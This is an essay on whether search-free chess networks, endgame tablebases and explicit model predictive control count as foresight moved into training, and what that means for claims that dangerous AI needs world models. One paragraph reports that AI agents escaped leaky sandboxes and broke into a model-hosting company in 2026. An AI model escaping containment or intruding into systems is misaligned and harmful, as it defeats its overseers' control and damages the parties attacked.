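# Displaced Foresight: Whether Search and Simulation During Training Count as Predicting Consequences

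## The dispute and the terms it uses

Chess and Go programs have traditionally chosen moves by generating possible continuations, judging where each one leads, and playing the move with the best prospects. Over the past decade, researchers have also built neural networks that play these games at expert level without examining any continuations when they move. People cite these networks in a wider argument about whether an artificial system must be able to predict the consequences of its actions before it can be dangerous. Some researchers, most prominently Yann LeCun, think it must. A network that wins at chess without predicting anything looks like a counterexample. One answer is that the foresight was moved to training, where a search program, a chess engine or a great many simulated games supplied it. "Displaced foresight" is a descriptive label for that answer, not an established term.

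### One position, two ways of judging it

In a chess position with White to move, White has a king on g1, a queen on d4, a rook on d1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a queen on a2, rooks on a8 and d8 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. White is a rook behind but can force checkmate. The queen captures the rook on d8 with check, and Black's only legal reply is to recapture with the other rook. White's rook then captures on d8, which is checkmate because Black's own pawns block the king's escape.

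A program can find the win by searching, which requires a model. In this literature, a model is anything that takes a state and an action and returns the next state or its likelihood. The rules of chess are an exact model. In other domains, the model might be a hand-built simulator or a neural network that learned from data how one state follows another. A tree search applies the model to every legal move, then to every legal reply, and so on. It then evaluates the positions at the ends of the branches and carries those evaluations back up the tree to choose the current move.

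Let V(s) be the value of a position s, which is an estimate of the final outcome (here, White's chance of winning). Let T(s, a) be the position that results from move a in s. The action value Q(s, a) is the value of that resulting position, so Q(s, a) = V(T(s, a)). The search sets V(s) to the highest Q(s, a) when White is to move and the lowest when Black is. Checkmate by White has the value 1. Black's only legal reply to the queen capture leads to a position from which White can mate, so the queen capture also has the value 1, and no other move can have a higher value.

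The program can't follow most branches to the end of the game, so at some depth it has to stop and estimate how good the position is. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues explain in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) that the strongest engines use a neural network for these estimates and search on top of them. The search takes a lot of computation. The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2024) estimates that Stockfish, the leading engine, evaluates roughly 5 million positions a second on a four-core processor, or about 250,000 in a twentieth of a second.

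The program could instead run the position through a neural network once, without any search, which is called a forward pass. The input is the board, written out as a string of symbols, and the output might be a probability for each legal move. A function that maps situations to actions is called a policy, and this network is a search-free policy because the program explores no sequences of future moves when choosing. If the network ranks the queen capture highest, it does so because training gave it numerical weights that turn boards of this sort into that move. No line of the program has generated Black's recapture or the mate. If the network outputs action values instead, the program runs it once for each legal move, about thirty times in an average position, and plays the move with the highest value. Whether the arithmetic inside a trained network might itself amount to working out future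 positions is an empirical question. If it does, the network has learned look-ahead that no programmer put there.

The network's weights can be learned through self-play, in which the program plays against copies or earlier versions of itself. Suppose it tries the queen capture by chance in one of these games and wins. The learning rule then makes the capture a little more likely in similar positions and raises the estimated value of those positions. If the program learns only from the outcomes it experiences, without a model of what each move leads to, the learning is model-free. The network can instead learn to reproduce the choices or evaluations of a teacher, such as a search engine or a large collection of games by strong human players. This is called distillation.

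Elo ratings measure playing strength, with or without search. A player rated d points above an opponent is expected to win a share of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the points, which is 76% for a lead of 200. Ratings are comparable only within one pool of players. The main search-free network of Ruoss and colleagues was rated 2895 against people on the website Lichess and 2299 against bots there, and they warn that ratings from their own tournament among engines are not directly comparable with Lichess ratings.

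### Planning before the game

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards such as wins and losses, has separate names for using a model when a decision is due and using it beforehand. Both names come from chapter 8 of the field's standard textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto. In decision-time planning, the program starts computing once the position is on the board, in order to choose one action. Alver and Precup (2022) describe the usual procedure in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The program runs the model forward from the current state, estimates the values of nearby states, picks an action, and then usually discards the estimates.

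In background planning, the program uses the model ahead of time to improve a stored value function or policy, often across many states at once. When one of those states comes up, the program only has to consult what it stored. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, defines background planning as planning that does not immediately improve the agent's next decision.

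Alver and Precup define planning of either style as a procedure that takes in a model and a policy and returns a policy that is better according to that model. The definition doesn't restrict when the procedure runs. So a player that answers instantly may still be acting on the results of planning, in the ordinary technical sense, provided that some earlier process used a model and stored the results. This supports the idea of displaced foresight, but only for training processes that used a model.

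"Amortised" describes the same shift of computation into training. Developers amortise a computation when they do it during training so that each later use takes little computation, much as a firm spreads the price of a machine over the years it runs. The word covers more than background planning. A network that learns to reproduce a chess engine's evaluations has amortised the engine's search, even if the network's learning procedure contains no model of chess.

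### The argument in three steps

With these terms the dispute runs as follows.

1. The sceptics' claim: dangerous pursuit of a goal needs a model that predicts the consequences of actions. A system without one may blunder, but it cannot steer events towards an outcome that people are trying to prevent.
2. The reply: search-free networks play at expert level without working out, when they move, what their moves will lead to. Competent pursuit of a goal therefore needs no such prediction.
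3. The rejoinder: these networks came out of training processes that did predict consequences. Their foresight moved from play into training, so they are no evidence that competence can do without it.

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning and now chairs AMI Labs, which builds world models, is the best-known source of the sceptics' claim. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he described world models as systems that predict how particular actions change the physical environment, according to the Chinese news report 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆* (2026). He added that large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting networks behind chatbots, lack a reliable grasp of cause and effect in the physical world. He gave his fullest definition in an April lecture, reported in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). A world model, he said,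 takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the resulting state. By that definition, the rules of chess are a world model of chess. In *AI for the Real World*, he told Gamble, an investor in his company, that a system must predict the consequences of its actions to act intelligently, that LLMs are "completely incapable of doing this", and that reasoning is a kind of search.

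So far this is a claim about intelligence, and fewer recorded statements extend it to danger. The closest is The Decoder's paraphrase of LeCun's argument, in a debate with the physicist Adam Brown, that LLMs cannot truly plan and so pose no existential threat at present. At Sciences Po in Paris in September 2026, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026), he questioned whether LLMs could endanger humanity at all, arguing that their abilities are very limited. Yet he told the audience at Brown University that almost no current agentic systems (systems that take actions in the world) can predict the outcome of what they do, and that acting in this way "might be dangerous". These remarks are compatible, because a system that cannot foresee results may cause damage by accident, while the sceptics' claim concerns the sustained pursuit of an outcome.

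The sceptics' claim that these systems can't predict consequences nevertheless came under some strain in 2026. In July, agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents were doing what people had asked of them and that the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were leaky. This explains how the agents got out, but not how systems with no ability to predict consequences carried out a break-in. LeCun begins to answer this in the interview with Gamble, where he exempts coding and mathematics from his general verdict because manipulating symbols is most of the reasoning in those fields. But that exemption weakens the sceptics' claim, since breaking into computers is largely a matter of code.

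The premise about prediction is much older than LLMs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, traces it to the psychologist Kenneth Craik and to Edward Tolman. Craik proposed in 1943 that organisms carry a small-scale model of reality in their heads. Tolman's rats took shortcuts they had never walked through a maze they had learned, which seemed to require a map, because a rat that had only memorized a sequence of turns could not have done this. The survey treats whether LLMs have such models as an open dispute. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) supports a milder form of the premise, that agents need the components of a world model to be reliable. According to the paper, current LLM agents have these components, but in fragments that are hard to inspect and update.

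The reply rests on results like that of Ruoss and colleagues, whose search-free network reached grandmaster level in fast games against people. They do not draw the conclusion about danger themselves. The sceptics claim that pursuing a goal competently always requires predicting consequences, so one solid counterexample is enough to refute them. This holds even if search helps, as it plainly does in chess. The reply is weakest in moving from winning a board game, where the rules are fixed and both players see everything, to pursuing goals where neither is true.

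Goldberg comes closest to stating the rejoinder. Commenting on the same network, he granted that it does no search when it plays but pointed out that "there is a lot of search going on in training". He was responding to a different claim, though. Some readers had taken the result to show that networks can learn the rules and strategy of chess purely by observing games, and had concluded that language models might learn meaning purely from text. Goldberg objected that the network had learned from the evaluations of a superhuman engine. Ruoss and colleagues supply another part of the argument when they write that a good approximation of Stockfish's search-based algorithm can be distilled. Neither text defends the claim that danger requires prediction. The three-step argument is therefore reconstructed from partial statements, and none of the people quoted here has endorsed all of it.

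### What the dispute turns on

Three questions decide the matter, and the first is whether the rejoinder is true of each training method. It clearly holds when the network learns from a search engine. When a network copies human players, any foresight was theirs, and the network received only their moves. Model-free self-play is even harder to judge. The rules of the game generate what happens next, so training uses a simulator, but the learner may never compare the results of moves it did not make.

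The word "predict" is also ambiguous. A value of 0.95 for White is a forecast of how the game will end, so in that sense every value network predicts consequences, but the value doesn't forecast the moves in between. LeCun's definition requires a prediction of the next state of the world, which a single number does not provide. The term "world model" doesn't help much, because it is loose. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks it has become a stand-in for everything that current AI lacks, according to 蒋 (2026), in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, and researchers have not agreed on what such a model should represent.

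The rejoinder may not rescue the sceptics' claim even if it is true. If every strong search-free player did inherit its skill from a process that looked ahead, the network would still win on its own, and knowing where the skill came from would not help its opponent. Anyone who infers that a system is harmless because it contains no predictive model would need a further reason to think that foresight from training works in chess but nowhere else.

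## Consequences computed in advance and stored in a table

An endgame tablebase is a database that gives the result under best play for every arrangement of a small number of chess pieces, and usually how many moves a win takes. It is the extreme case of foresight moved to an earlier time, because a program works out every consequence before the game starts and leaves almost no calculation to a player who consults the tables.

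### Working backwards from checkmate

Programs build these tables by retrograde analysis, which starts from positions where the game is over and works back one move at a time. For the ending in which White has a king and a rook and Black has only a king, the program first lists every legal position, once with White to move and once with Black to move.

1. It marks every position in which Black is in checkmate. In one of them Black's king is on a8, White's king is on b6 and the rook is on c8.
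2. It looks for positions with White to move in which at least one move reaches a marked position. If the rook stands on c1 instead of c8, White mates by moving it to c8. The program marks this as a win in one half-move (a move by one player).
3. It looks for positions with Black to move in which every legal move leads to a marked win for White. With Black's king on b8, White's king on b6 and the rook on c1, the only legal move is to a8, which allows the mate above. Black loses in two half-moves.
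4. It repeats steps 2 and 3. With White's king on b5 and White to move, a king move to b6 reaches the position in step 3, so White wins in three half-moves.

The program stops when a full pass marks no new positions. Every position still unmarked is a draw, such as one where Black can capture an undefended rook.

White needs only one good move, provided that every Black reply to it fails. The mathematician Richard Bellman had put this into an equation in a 1965 paper, which Haworth (2020) reprints in *Thomas Ströhlein's Endgame Tables*. Let f(p) be 1 if position p, with White to move, is a win for White, 0 if it is a draw and −1 if it is a loss. Then f(p) = max min f(p′), where p′ is the position after a White move and a Black reply, the maximum is over White's moves and the minimum is over Black's replies. A tree search backs up values in the same way, but the equation covers every position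 at once.

Bellman thought the equation was impractical to compute for the whole of chess because there are too many positions. He proposed solving endings in layers instead. Captures and pawn moves can't be undone, so they always lead to a simpler class of positions, and a program that solves the simpler classes first can look up their results when it solves the harder ones.

### What the tables hold

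The complete set of tables for up to seven pieces, kings included, was finished in 2018. The seven-piece tables alone cover 423,836,835,667,331 positions in 18.4 terabytes, according to revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. That is about a third of a bit per position.

Eight pieces allow nearly a hundred times as many positions as seven, about 3.8 × 10^16. *Op1*, the chess website Lichess's announcement of a partial eight-piece set, describes how Marc Bourzutschky reduced this number by keeping only positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither pawn can promote until something is captured, so every non-capturing move leads to another position of the same type, and every capture leads to a seven-piece position that is already solved. The set can therefore be solved without the rest of the eight-piece endings. It takes up 63 tebibytes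 and covers 1.3% of eight-piece positions, but about half of the eight-piece endings that people and engines reach. Lichess says that a full eight-piece set is "not on the horizon".

ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) reports that the longest forced mate in the seven-piece tables takes 549 moves. Bourzutschky had by then found an eight-piece position that takes 584 moves, counted to "conversion", meaning mate or a capture or promotion that keeps the win. He prefers this measure because a few early captures or promotions can inflate a count of moves to mate. In the 549-move record, White promotes a pawn to a knight after six moves, and the difficult part starts there. Tournament rules would let the defender claim a draw long before the end of such a win. But no program could find one by searching during a game, so foresight stored in advance can reach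 further than search during play.

A program that plays from these tables still does a little computation. Lichess' server applies the rules to find the position after each legal move, and looks up those positions as well as the current one. If a table listed the best move for each position, the program wouldn't need to apply the rules to look ahead.

### A controller that solves its problem in advance

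Engineers make the same trade in control systems, where the states are continuous and cannot all be listed. Model predictive control is a form of decision-time planning used to steer systems such as chemical plants and vehicles. At each time step, the controller uses a model to predict the effects of a sequence of control inputs over a short horizon. It finds the sequence that minimizes an objective function within the physical limits, applies the first input, and starts again at the next step.

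In *The explicit linear quadratic regulator for constrained systems*, Bemporad, Morari and colleagues (2002) showed that all of this optimisation can be done beforehand when the model is linear and the cost quadratic. They treated the current state as an unknown and solved the problem for all states at once. The solution is a piecewise linear function, which divides the states into regions and gives a fixed linear formula for the best input in each. During operation, the controller finds the region containing the current state and evaluates that region's formula.

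A one-variable example shows why the two controllers agree. *Optimal Control* (2023), a set of student exercises from Linköping University, uses the system x₁ = x₀ + u₀, which adds the input u to the state x. Suppose the controller looks two steps ahead, must keep each input between −1 and 1, and minimises u₀² + u₁² + x₁² + x₂², which penalises both effort and distance from zero.

The live optimiser can start with the last input. As long as x₁ is between −2 and 2, the best u₁ is −x₁/2, and the two terms that depend on u₁ then add up to x₁²/2. The remaining cost is u₀² + 1.5(x₀ + u₀)², which is smallest at u₀ = −0.6x₀. If that breaks the limit, the best input is the limit itself. When x₀ is beyond ±3, the second input hits its limit as well, but the first is already at its own limit by then, so the rule for u₀ doesn't change. Since none of this depended on the particular value of x₀, an engineer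 can do the algebra once and store the result:

- if x is between −5/3 and 5/3, apply u = −0.6x;
- if x is above 5/3, apply u = −1;
- if x is below −5/3, apply u = 1.

At x = 1 the stored law gives −0.6. An optimiser working from scratch at x = 1 finds the inputs −0.6 and −0.2, with a total cost of 0.60. A controller that looked only one step ahead would use a coefficient of 0.5 instead of 0.6, giving the inputs −0.5 and −0.25 and a total cost of 0.625, so the stored coefficient also reflects the second step. At x = 3 the optimiser would apply −1.8 if there were no limit, but the limit restricts it to −1, which is also what the stored law gives. The stored law therefore gives the same input as an optimiser that takes x₁ and x₂ into account, although neither appears in the law.

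The agreement holds in general. *Explicit Model Predictive Control*, a reference entry on the method, describes the stored law as a lookup table of linear gains whose outputs are "exactly the same" as those of the online optimisation. Nazarathy (2012), in *MATH4406 (Control Theory) HW6 (Unit 6)*, has students check this on an example from the 2002 paper. In an earlier version of the work, *Explicit solution of model predictive control via multiparametric quadratic programming*, Bemporad (2000) noted that the stored controller also has all the stability and performance properties of the online one.

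The drawback is the storage required, as in chess. The number of regions typically grows combinatorially as engineers divide time more finely, according to *On Linear Critical-Region Boundaries in Continuous-Time Multiparametric Optimal Control* (2026). Finding the right region can still be fast. *Certifiable Explicit Model Predictive Control for Spacecraft Rendezvous under Bounded Disturbances* (2026) stores its control law as a binary search tree, so the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of regions. The law covers only a range of states that the designers specify in advance.

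### A network compared with perfect play

A neural network is also a formula that covers more situations than anyone could list, but its answers aren't guaranteed to match those of a search. Tablebases let researchers count how often the two differ. In *On the Road to Perfection?* (2021), Haque, Wei and Müller tested the open-source program Leela Chess Zero, which learns from self-play, on every non-trivial position in nine endings with three or four pieces. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

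The experiment used two snapshots of the same network. The weak one, from early in training, had a self-play Elo of 1717, and the strong one had 3062. Each snapshot played both with and without search. Without search, it chose the move to which it gave the highest probability. With search, the program ran 400 simulations per move, each of which extended the tree of possible continuations and used the network to evaluate the position it reached.

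| Mistakes found by Haque and colleagues | Positions | Weak, alone | Weak, with search | Strong, alone | Strong, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and pawn v king | 8,596 | 390 | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| King and queen v king and queen | 2,055,004 | 175,623 | 12,740 | 3,075 | 36 |
| King and queen v king and rook | 1,579,833 | 141,104 | 3,750 | 4,011 | 46 |
| King and pawn v king and pawn | 4,733,080 | 474,896 | 41,763 | 20,884 | 423 |
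| All nine endings (sum) | 20,687,264 | 2,062,448 | 171,949 | 47,586 | 714 |

Without any search at the time of the move, the weak network made mistakes in about 10% of positions and the strong one in 0.23%, so the whole improvement came from training. The strong network without search even made fewer mistakes than the weak network with search, both in total and in every ending where either made any, except queen against rook. Training can therefore replace some of the search at the time of the move, but it didn't replace all of it, because adding search to the strong network removed about 98.5% of its remaining mistakes.

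In queen against rook, the strong network on its own also erred more often at depths (numbers of half-moves to mate) where few positions exist, and the other four-piece endings looked similar. A table's answers could not have this pattern. It is what one would expect if the network had learned from examples and had seen few of those positions, but Haque and colleagues did not check this against the training games and list it as future work.

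Search occasionally made the program's play worse. In one position White has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2, and Black has a king on b1 and a pawn on g7. Pushing the pawn to d4 wins, and the strong network alone narrowly preferred it. But the network overestimated the position after a king move, so with up to 1,600 simulations the program moved its king instead, which only draws. With 2,700 or more, it pushed the pawn. A live search that stops early depends on the network's estimates, which can be a worse guide than the network's first choice of move.

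This evidence all comes from one program playing with very few pieces, where a short search can often determine the outcome. The gap between playing with and without search may be quite different in a full middlegame.

### Whose foresight a table has

A player who follows a seven-piece chess endgame table never loses a winning position, whatever the defender does. But the table only records results, and it would still give the old ones if the rules changed. The program that built the table applied the rules to every position, which is planning in Alver and Precup's sense, so the claim of displaced foresight is plainly true here.

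The philosopher Ned Block used a similar machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to argue against the idea that intelligence is just a capacity to respond sensibly in conversation. Suppose programmers list every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with that sentence and types the next line. After the judge's reply, it finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. The machine would converse as well as a person, but Block held that it had the intelligence of a toaster, and that any intelligence it displayed belonged to the programmers. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it.

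Block denied that his argument makes every program's intelligence its programmers'. He accepted that a machine could have intelligence of its own, but objected that a purely behavioural definition can't distinguish such a machine from one that only echoes its programmers. Chess tables fit his description of an echo less neatly, since nobody who worked on the seven-piece tables knew how to win in 549 moves. People set up the computation, but the foresight it produced exceeded their own.

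Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, discussed consciousness and giant lookup tables in a 2008 blog post, *GAZP vs. GLUT*. He argued that if a table's answers describe an inner life just as a person's would, this can't be a coincidence, and the explanation must lie in whatever process filled the table. If that process simulated a person in detail, the consciousness was in that simulation. A table's history makes no difference to what it does now, since a table with the same entries that arose by chance would give the same answers. But a good table is so unlikely to arise by chance that anyone who found one should infer that something had computed it.

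Yudkowsky's argument is about what explains the play, and there the rejoinder is strong. Reliable play in endings like these must come from somewhere, and for tablebases it came from exhaustive calculation. Block's argument is about what to credit to the machine itself, and by his standard the table foresees nothing. Both questions matter for search-free players.

The main objection to Block's example is its size. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber argued in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) that the physical universe could store answers only for conversations too short to count as a test. Block had anticipated the general complaint and replied that a merely possible machine is enough to refute a definition. Even if he is right about definitions, size matters for deciding what real systems are doing. Seven-piece tables exist, eight-piece tables are out of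 reach for now, and a game of chess starts with 32 pieces. A network that plays the whole game well can't be a table of this kind, because it has to produce good moves in positions that no earlier computation examined.

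## Networks trained to copy a search engine or human players

An engine can compute consequences for a large sample of chess positions, though not for all of them, and a neural network can learn to generalise from the results. The clearest example is ChessBench, the dataset that Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind built to train their search-free network. They downloaded 10 million human games played on Lichess in February 2023, extracted every distinct position, and had Stockfish 16 evaluate each legal move in each position for 50 milliseconds. This gave them 15.3 billion action values for about 530 million positions. A single copy of Stockfish running continuously would have needed about 8,864 days, or 24 years.

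### From a search to a number

Stockfish scores a position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Ruoss and colleagues converted each score c into a winning chance w = 1/(1 + exp(−0.00368208c)), so a one-pawn advantage becomes 59% and a five-pawn advantage 86%. When Stockfish finds a forced mate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of a score, and they recorded every such case as 100%. Endgame tablebases usually keep the number of moves, but ChessBench discarded it, which caused trouble when the network had to finish games.

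The network is a transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the largest version has 270 million weights. Its input is a position, written as 77 symbols, and one move. Its output is a set of probabilities over 128 equal bins that divide the range from 0% to 100%. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

−Σ q(z) log P(z | s, a),

where the sum runs over the bins z, P(z | s, a) is the probability that the network gives to bin z for move a in position s, and q(z) is the target. The target is a narrow bell curve around Stockfish's value, with a standard deviation of three-quarters of a bin. If Stockfish gives a move a 62% chance of winning, the target puts about 49% on the bin that contains 62%, 28% on the bin below and 18% on the bin above. The loss is smallest when the network's probabilities match these, and a near miss costs less than a wide one.

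Stockfish's search enters this formula only through q, the single number the network receives from each 50-millisecond search. The loss has no term for the next position, the opponent's reply or the line of play that Stockfish expected.

### Three ways to choose a move

Ruoss and colleagues trained networks on three kinds of label and built a policy from each.

- For the action-value policy, the program scores each legal move by averaging the bins, weighted by their probabilities, and plays the move with the highest score.
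- For the cloning policy, the network learns to name the engine's best move a*, with the loss −log P(a* | s). The program runs it once and plays the legal move with the highest probability.
- For the state-value policy, the network learns the value of a position without reference to any move. The program uses the rules to generate the position after each legal move, runs the network on each one, and plays the move that leaves the opponent with the lowest value.

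The state-value policy therefore looks one move ahead, using the rules of chess as its model, although Ruoss and colleagues classify it as a policy without explicit search. The action-value policy runs the network just as many times but never generates a new board, so comparing the two is a small test of whether looking one move ahead helps.

The test used networks with 9 million weights. When all three learned from the same million games, the action-value policy finished 235 Elo points above the state-value policy, but it also had about thirty times as much data, because it had a value for each legal move instead of one for each position. When all three had the same number of training examples, the action-value and state-value policies performed about equally, finishing 252 and 264 points above the cloning policy, each with a margin of error of 22. Looking one move ahead gave no measurable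 advantage over values that already contained the results of a much deeper search.

The cloning policy's expected score against either of the others is less than a fifth of the points. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that this is largely because its labels cover only the best move. Labels that give a value for every move also show which alternatives are nearly as good and which lose at once. The network's gain from the engine's foresight thus depends heavily on how much of that foresight the labels record.

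### How much of the teacher's strength survived

In a tournament among engines, the 270-million-weight network rated 2299 and its teacher 2711. By the Elo formula, that gap of 412 gives the student about 8.5% of the points, such as 17 draws and 83 losses in 100 games. Separate games against bots on Lichess produced almost the same gap, with the teacher at 2713. The teacher was a handicapped Stockfish that had to spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move, however hopeless. When Stockfish had 1.5 seconds per position, about the same total time, and its own search decided how to divide it, it rated 2935.

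Giving the engine more search time did not produce a stronger student, at least among the small networks. Ruoss and colleagues relabelled a million games with engine time limits of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 seconds. Networks with 9 million weights trained on these labels solved 84.0%, 85.4%, 84.3% and 83.3% of 1,000 puzzles, respectively, and differences of that size could easily be chance. Larger networks did help, with accuracy on 10,000 puzzles rising from 88.9% at 9 million weights to 95.4% at 270 million. The small networks were apparently limited by how much of the engine's evaluations they could learn. Whether the largest network would have benefited from labels produced by deeper search is unknown.

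Because the networks did not count moves to mate, they had trouble finishing won games. In one game against a person rated 2145, the smallest network could have forced mate in three with a knight check on h6. It chose a knight check on d6 instead, which mates in five, because both moves fell into the top bin. Such a network may not follow the same winning plan on its next move, so it can switch between plans until the game is drawn. To prevent this, Ruoss and colleagues had the program play Stockfish's choice whenever the network's top five moves all had values above 99% and Stockfish agreed.

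A second patch covered draws by repetition. The network receives only the current position, so it cannot detect that a position is about to occur for the third time. The program checked for this and set the value of any such move to 50%.

### What the rating of 2895 measures

The network's best-known rating, 2895, comes from 174 blitz games against people on Lichess, and its 2299 against bots comes from 228 games. Ruoss and colleagues anchored their tournament ratings to the lower figure. The two ratings are on different scales because people and bots on Lichess rarely play each other. On a single scale, a 596-point gap would give the higher-rated player an expected score of about 97%. Ruoss and colleagues also suggest that the ratings differ because people tend to resign lost games, so the network doesn't have to finish them, and because bots may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more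 severely.

*Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questioned whether 2895 amounted to grandmaster strength. The grandmaster title requires a rating of 2500 from FIDE, the international chess federation. The writer guessed that Lichess ratings run 200 to 300 points higher than FIDE ratings, and perhaps much higher at the top. He also pointed out that people have to seek out a bot to play it, so its opponents may not be typical. One of Ruoss's co-authors replied that the bot had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 at blitz and had lost only 2 of its 365 games, and the writer changed his view.

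Six straight wins are good evidence about blitz, since a player would manage this against an equal opponent less than 2% of the time. The 365 games are weaker evidence, because the opponents ranged from beginners to grandmasters and the results were unpublished. These results can't settle a point raised by a commenter on the post, that a player that doesn't search gets no better with more time, while people do.

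In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid the word "grandmaster" because, they note, none of the search-free networks has played at classical time controls, which give each player hours. The only record they found outside online play was a five-game exhibition. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports such a match, in which a Leela Chess Zero network without search won all five games against a player rated above 2100.

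Search-free play at the level of a strong amateur would be an equally good counterexample, so the dispute about foresight doesn't depend on the title.

### Memorisation, and what readers inferred

If the network had only stored its training positions, it would be a compressed version of the tables in the last section. Ruoss and colleagues found that 14.7% of the positions in 1,000 later games also occur in the training data, mostly from the opening, where many games begin with the same moves. They kept these positions in the test set so that it would still resemble real play. Only 1.33% of the 10,000 puzzles start from a training position, so recall of those positions would explain at most 1.33 of the 95.4 percentage points that the network scored.

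They also removed duplicate positions before training, so the network saw the common openings only a handful of times. It passed through the whole dataset fewer than three times, and the dataset contains 57 values for every weight. The loss on unseen games did not rise during training, as it would have if the network had begun to memorise. This rules out the recall of whole positions. The network could still recognise fragments that recur in new positions, such as a king shut in by its own pawns, as experienced players do.

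Goldberg agrees that the network generalises, but he rejects four conclusions that readers drew and that Ruoss and colleagues never claimed: that the network learned purely from watching games, that it learned the rules, that it plays like a grandmaster, and that the set-up contained no knowledge of chess.

He is right that the action-value network did not learn the rules. The program supplies the legal moves, and the network never trained on illegal ones. When Ruoss and colleagues let it choose among all 1,968 possible moves, it chose a legal one in 0.5% of test positions. But the cloning network chose a legal move in 99.5% of them, so networks of this kind can learn how the pieces move if the training target rewards it.

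Goldberg disputes the claim about grandmasters by imagining a position with two rooks against a bare king. Almost every move has a winning chance of 100%, so the network may shuffle its rooks forever, which no strong player would do. He also argues that calling Stockfish to finish such games contradicts the claim of play without search. The LessWrong post treats these objections as less serious, since a player can reach a high level without knowing about repetition as long as opponents don't exploit the gap. Goldberg's point about Stockfish still applies to the rating of 2895, because the program that earned it used a search engine in some won positions.

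Goldberg's objection about learning from games bears most directly on displaced foresight. Someone who only watches games sees many moves and one result, and has to work out which moves led to it. Winners make mistakes, and many of their moves are neither good nor bad, so Goldberg expected that a network trained to copy them would end up with a "very poor, and confused, strategy". This is the credit assignment problem, which he considers perhaps the biggest challenge in reinforcement learning. Stockfish's labels remove it by grading each move. By his argument, the search solved a problem in training that the network could hardly have solved alone.

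### The teacher's teachers

The values in ChessBench depend on more than 50 milliseconds of search. According to Ruoss and colleagues, the developers of Stockfish 16 trained its small evaluation network on value estimates from an earlier version of Stockfish, which used rules of thumb that people had written. The earlier engine therefore combined human judgement about chess with search, the small network learned to approximate its values, and Stockfish 16 searched using that network. The transformer then learned to approximate the values from that search.

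So the rejoinder is true of ChessBench at two stages, since engines applied the rules of chess to imagined positions at both. Each new engine could improve on the network it inherited because it searched again. But Ruoss and colleagues think a network trained to copy an engine is unlikely to do much better than the engine that labelled its data, and theirs fell 412 points short.

Other researchers have used the same method. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes a search-free transformer trained on labels from Stockfish 17.

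### Copying people instead

Maia, a family of networks that began in 2020, tests Goldberg's expectation. Its developers first trained a separate network for each range of ratings to predict the moves of human players. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest version, Maia-3, which was trained on blitz games from Lichess to predict the person's move and the result of the game. Its input was the current position, the previous seven positions and both players' ratings. On 884,049 positions from games it had not seen, its first choice matched the person's move 57.1% of the time, compared with 55.9% for the best earlier system.

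Any foresight behind these labels was the players' own, because no engine supplied them. The players had a few minutes each for a whole game, so they can't have calculated much, although Monroe and colleagues left out moves made when a player's clock was running low. The claim that consequences were "predicted during training" is strictly false here, because training involved no prediction beyond guessing moves and results. Defenders of the rejoinder have to say instead that the network inherited foresight from the human players.

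*CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) measured how well such networks play by matching each one over 1,000 games against Stockfish, set to 2000 on the engine's own rating scale, which is neither FIDE's nor Lichess's. With both rating inputs at 2800, Maia-3 scored about 83% of the points, for a rating of 2271. DeepMind's 270-million-weight network scored about 95%, for a rating of 2505. The network that copied people came within about 230 points of the one that copied Stockfish's evaluations. That is much stronger play than Goldberg's "confused" strategy, even if the credit assignment problem is real.

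| Network (no tree search) | Weights | What it learned to copy | Elo, Monroe and colleagues | Elo, Badanin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, small | 9 million | Stockfish 16 values | 2044 | 2403 |
| DeepMind, medium | 136 million | Stockfish 16 values | 2257 | 2584 |
| DeepMind, large | 270 million | Stockfish 16 values | 2299 | 2505 |
| Leela-CF, most probable move | 191 million | Leela's searches | 2374 | not tested |
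| Leela-CF, best value after each legal move | 191 million | Leela's searches, game results | 2466 | not tested |
| Maia-3 | 79 million | human moves and results | not tested | 2271 |
| Badanin's base network | 210 million | human moves | not tested | 1837 |
| ChessLFM | 231 million | Stockfish | not tested | 1687 |

The two columns of ratings can't be merged. DeepMind's large network gains 206 points between them and the small one gains 359, so no single correction converts one scale to the other. The medium network is rated above the large one in Badanin's tests, probably because a rating based on games against a single opponent depends on how well a network does against that particular opponent.

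In Badanin's column, learning from a teacher that searches seems to help a great deal. DeepMind's smallest network beats Maia-3 with about a ninth of the weights, although it runs once for every legal move, while Maia-3 runs once per turn. But ChessLFM, a general-purpose language model fine-tuned to imitate Stockfish, rates 150 points below Badanin's base network, which learned from 1.07 billion games between people. The design of the network, the form of the labels and the amount of data can evidently matter more than how far ahead the teacher looked. The sources contain no experiment that trained one network from scratch twice, once to copy people and once to copy an engine, with everything else equal.

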